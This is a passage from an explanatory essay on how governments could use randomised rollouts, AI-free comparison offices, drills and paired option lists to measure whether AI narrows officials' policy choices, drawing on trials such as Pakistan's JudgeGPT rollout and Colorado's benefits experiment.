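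## Keeping comparison groups on purpose

Governments could keep some officials working without AI, because simulated officials are a poor substitute for them. A housing ministry with 40 regional offices, for example, could introduce an AI system to the offices in random order, leave a few permanently without it, switch it off on chosen days, or give two teams the same problem and let only one use AI.

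| Design | Outcome measured | Comparison | Effect identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order of rollout | Options on the first list for each decision | Offices with the system and offices still waiting | Adopting the system, until the last office gets it |
| Offices without AI | The same, recorded for years, plus staff skills | Offices chosen by lot to stay without AI and the rest | Long-term use, including lost skill |
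| Drills | Options listed and time taken | The same office with access on and off | How far the office now depends on AI |
| Paired option lists | Which options each team lists | Teams with and without AI on the same problem | How AI changes what today's officials think of |

### Judges who waited their turn

Few governments can train everybody at once, so some offices have to wait for a new AI system anyway. If the ministry picks those offices by lottery, managers' enthusiasm for AI can't explain a difference between them and the offices that already have the system, except by chance.

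Pakistan's courts introduced JudgeGPT, an AI assistant, with a comparison group. It combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a library of Pakistani laws and rulings. The AEA RCT Registry's *Update Document April 2024 Re-randomization* (2024) reports that in February 2024 researchers drew lots to give 488 of 980 trial judges access at once, and planned to give the other 492 access in November. It also reports that another 205 judges then asked for JudgeGPT. Adding these eager judges to the waiting group would have spoiled the comparison, so the researchers pooled them with the 492 and drew lots again.

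*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports that the trial eventually covered 1,559 judges. Of these, 1,197 got JudgeGPT and lessons in using it, 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course. The judicial academy had asked for a large first group because demand was high. Because the group sizes were so uneven, comparing the 1,197 judges with the 182 is only about as precise as comparing two groups of 316.

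Once every office has the system, a random rollout can no longer reveal harm that develops slowly, so there is a case for leaving a few offices without AI permanently. The ministry should choose these at random too, because offices that volunteered might have unusually good staff or stubborn managers.

Officials increasingly ask language models to summarise evidence and suggest a policy, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank. Many offices already have some kind of AI, but a ministry can still randomise how they use it. Without taking the tool away from anyone, it could randomly assign some offices to consult the system before drawing up their own options and others to consult it only afterwards.

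### A thousand decisions that count as 294

Officials in the same office read one another's drafts, so if only half of them had an AI system, its suggestions would soon reach the rest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way effects spread. For a ministry, this usually means randomly assigning whole offices to use the AI system or go without it, which statisticians call cluster randomisation.

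It makes the results less precise, because decisions from one office tend to be alike. A cautious manager may shorten every list of options that leaves her office, so her office's 25th list adds less information than the first list from somewhere else. The design effect measures this loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of decisions per office and ρ is the correlation between decisions in the same office. Forty offices with 25 decisions each provide 1,000 decisions. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 1,000 decisions carry as much information as about 294 independent ones (1,000 ÷ 3.4).

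Suppose 20 offices have AI and 20 don't, and the number of options per list has a standard deviation of five. The estimated difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 1.1 options, compared with 0.6 if all 1,000 decisions were independent. The ministry would probably detect a loss of two options but could easily miss a loss of one.

Collecting more decisions from the same offices would hardly help. A hundred from each would make 4,000 decisions, but these would provide only as much information as 367 independent ones. No number of decisions from these offices could provide more than 400 independent ones would. If the 4,000 came from 160 offices instead, they would be equivalent to 1,176 independent decisions. A small country may not have 160 comparable offices, so it might have to run the trial jointly with its neighbours.

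### Regions with different shares of AI users

Effects can also spread between offices, which may copy one another's plans or hire the same consultants. Researchers can measure this spread by varying the share of offices using AI from region to region.

In the 40-option example, a country that relies completely on AI loses five options through its own reliance. Suppose an office loses two of these by using AI itself, and the other three once every office in its region uses it. The world's average reliance of 0.7 removes seven more options everywhere.

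| Share of the region's offices using AI | Options in offices without AI | Options in offices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | – |
| Half | 21.5 | 19.5 |
| All | – | 18 |

In the mixed region, offices with AI consider two fewer options than offices without it. Researchers who looked only at that region would miss the 1.5 options that the offices without AI have also lost because of their neighbours. Comparing the region without AI to the region where every office uses it shows the full loss of five options.

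But the region without AI still loses options because the rest of the world relies on AI, just as a country that refuses it does. Offices in the fully reliant region have lost 12 options, but the comparison would show a loss of only five, however long the ministry protected the region without AI.

Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of judges who had received JudgeGPT and the lessons, because Pakistan publishes court statistics by district, not by judge. They estimate that a district with the median share, 20%, resolved 1,848 more cases a year than a district with none, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Appeals did not become more frequent. The estimate includes any effect on other judges in the same district, but not an effect on all districts at once, because the model's period effects would absorb it.

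Economists can estimate such wider effects in special cases. Munro (2026), in *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets*, studied Chile, where an algorithm assigns children to schools. Giving families information about school quality seemed to raise poorer families' access to good schools by nearly 1.5 percentage points. But good schools have limited places, so informed families compete with one another. When Munro accounted for this, the effect fell to 0.5 points. He could do so because the algorithm's rules are known, but nobody knows the rules by which dropping a policy in one country affects what officials consider in another.

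*Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) does without such rules. Its method models how average outcomes change over time in groups with different exposure, then projects what would happen if everyone or no one received the treatment. The method worked on a simulated online platform. To use it on governments, researchers would have to trust the model's projection of a world without AI, which would differ greatly from anything they could observe during the trial.

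### Alternate weeks in Colorado

A drill is a planned loss of access to AI systems. Unlike someone studying an unexpected cut-off, a ministry running a drill can choose the dates at random, count policy options beforehand and switch off every supplier's system at once.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that worked much like a series of drills. Eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado wrote follow-up questions for old cases, ten cases a week, with an AI tool one week and without it the next. They produced 788 drafts for 200 claims. The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and reviewers who did not know how each draft was written showed no clear preference. The officials asked slightly more questions with the tool, 4.3 on average instead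 of 3.8.

The reviewers also compared the AI's unedited drafts with the questions the department had originally sent. They preferred the AI's drafts in 54% of comparisons and the originals in 31%. But they also preferred what officials wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. Magesh and colleagues suggest that these officials may have been more expert than average, under less time pressure, or more careful because they were in a trial. If the department had compared the AI's drafts only with archived documents, it might have concluded that AI would improve its work.

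A single drill shows how an office copes without AI today, and repeating it regularly could show whether staff are losing skill. If an office listed 24 options in its first annual drill and 18 in its fifth, while offices that had never adopted AI still listed 24, lost skill would be a likely explanation. Some drills should be unannounced, because officials who know the date can postpone difficult problems until the drill is over.

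### Two lists for one problem

Paired lists of policy options, some written with AI and some without, are the most direct test of whether AI changes which policies officials think of. A ministry would randomly divide officials into teams, give every team the same problem, such as a sudden rise in rents, and let only half the teams use AI.

It would need several teams of each kind, because AI can lengthen each list while making the lists more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found this pattern in short stories: AI ideas improved individual stories but made them less varied as a group. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which people using ChatGPT came up with more ideas each, but different people's ideas were more alike. With three policy teams of each kind, the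 result might be:

| | Options per team | Options on all three lists | Options on only one list | Different options in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 7 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Without AI | 5 | 2 | 9 | 11 |

If each team were a government, AI would have widened every government's choice by two options. But the governments together would have thought of two fewer policies, which could matter later to any of them that looks abroad for ideas. A ministry that compared only one pair of teams would not detect that loss.

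The ministry would also want to know which subjects had disappeared. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, offer a way to find out. They asked AI models for climate solutions, collected 105,600 answers and sorted the key terms into 48 topics. A manual check found the sorting 89% accurate. They measured which topics became rarer after post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The study covered only AI models, but researchers could sort officials' lists in the same way, preferably without knowing which teams had used AI.

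AI may widen the lists of policy options. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compared AI models with human researchers on reforms to Chinese social security, and judged the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 the more innovative. Its proposals coordinated several government departments and included targets and timetables. The assessment was qualitative, though, and did not compare officials who had AI with officials who did not.

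Paired lists would be most useful if ministries started making them soon. Once officials repeat AI's suggestions from memory, lists made with and without AI could look alike even if both had narrowed.

### What governments have measured so far

None of the field experiments in public administration reports how many policy options officials considered. Magesh and colleagues came closest by counting follow-up questions. Four of the eight Colorado officials said the tool sometimes or often led them to topics they might have missed, which hints that it broadened what they considered, but these were topics such as why somebody left a job, not policy options. Mehmood and colleagues counted the legal arguments in judges' written opinions and found no significant fall.

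Other experiments measured how well people did a set task:

- At the Central Bank of Ireland, 143 staff took part in a randomised trial described in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025). AI improved the quality of answers about documents by 17%, but the evidence across both tasks, which also included data analysis, was mixed.
- At the National Bank of Slovakia, Marsal and Perkowski, in *A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI*, gave randomly chosen staff access to AI and found large gains in quality and efficiency for most participants.
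- In Los Angeles, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations on the rules for food aid. Those without AI got 49% of the questions right, and those who saw a chatbot's suggestions did 21 percentage points better on average.

Leigh and Wong (2024), in *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, planned a trial in which Australian public servants would each do four fictional tasks, two with AI and two without, and senior colleagues would mark the quality of their answers. Someone could easily have counted the policy options in the same answers. But with 10 to 20 participants, the trial would have detected only a large difference.

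The biggest government trials don't help either. Australia issued more than 5,765 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, but agencies nominated the staff who got them, according to the Australian Government. Britain's Copilot experiment involved 20,000 civil servants, and UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025) lists user satisfaction and reduced effort among the experiment's aims. Either government could have asked a random sample of participants to save their first list of options for each decision.

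### Objections from the finance ministry

A finance ministry might well object to withholding a tool that saves time. The UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* puts the saving in the Copilot experiment at nearly two working weeks per person each year. If four offices with 50 officials each went without AI, they would lose up to 400 weeks of work a year, or about nine full-time staff.

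That is a real drawback, but a ministry can reduce it by letting those offices use AI for minutes and letters and withholding it only when officials draw up options. The benefit of AI is also less certain for some tasks. The Colorado officials saved almost no time, and in Los Angeles a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy on easy questions by two-thirds. But caseworkers without AI got about half the answers wrong, and it would be hard to justify leaving families with worse advice for the sake of an experiment. Comparison groups are easier to defend in early policy work, where nobody yet knows whether AI helps.

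Staff may also use AI without permission. In Pakistan, 55% of the judges without access to JudgeGPT said they often used generative AI, although only about a quarter of all the judges had been familiar with it before the trial. Giving judges access and lessons raised the figure by only 13 percentage points. If using AI removed two options from a judge's list, the two groups would differ by only 0.13 × 2 = 0.26 options on average. Researchers could divide 0.26 by 0.13 to recover the true effect of two, provided the lottery affected the lists only through the use of AI. But this would also multiply the margin of error by nearly eight. Blocking AI on office computers and holding drills in a room without phones would help.

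Skills could decay even in offices that never use AI. Their experienced staff will retire, and the recruits who replace them may have relied on AI throughout university. Ambitious officials may prefer to work somewhere with better tools. After ten years, such an office could consider fewer options than it once did, and comparing it with offices that use AI would understate how much AI had narrowed the options they consider. The ministry could train the AI-free office's staff to prevent this, but if it trained them better than it used to train everyone, the comparison would overstate the narrowing. Records of who worked in that office and what training they had would help researchers judge which error was larger.

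The training could be worth having for its own sake. According to an article in Computer Weekly, policymakers have traditionally built their expertise by gathering evidence and turning it into proposals, which language models now do quickly. One remedy discussed in the article is to keep some of these basic tasks for junior officials. An office without AI would be a natural place for them to learn.

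Governments may still not want to pay for comparison groups. A minister who has just announced large savings from AI has little reason to fund a study that might find a hidden drawback. The OECD's *Generative AI experimentation in government* (2026) finds that few governments systematically measure the performance or impact of their AI. In Britain, the trade department's *Generative AI in government* (2024) did propose giving an AI tool to some users at random and comparing them with a control group, but noted that this might not always be feasible.

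She may be more interested in backup capacity. If a supplier failed or a foreign government cut off access, four offices that could still work without AI would handle the most urgent decisions and could teach the others. This purpose conflicts somewhat with research, because a backup office should have the best staff available, while a comparison office needs typical staff. Choosing the offices by lot and then paying for regular training in all 40 would be a reasonable compromise.

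Such a backup would also make the government less afraid of its AI supplier, so researchers who studied that government would underestimate how strongly fear limits governments without a backup.
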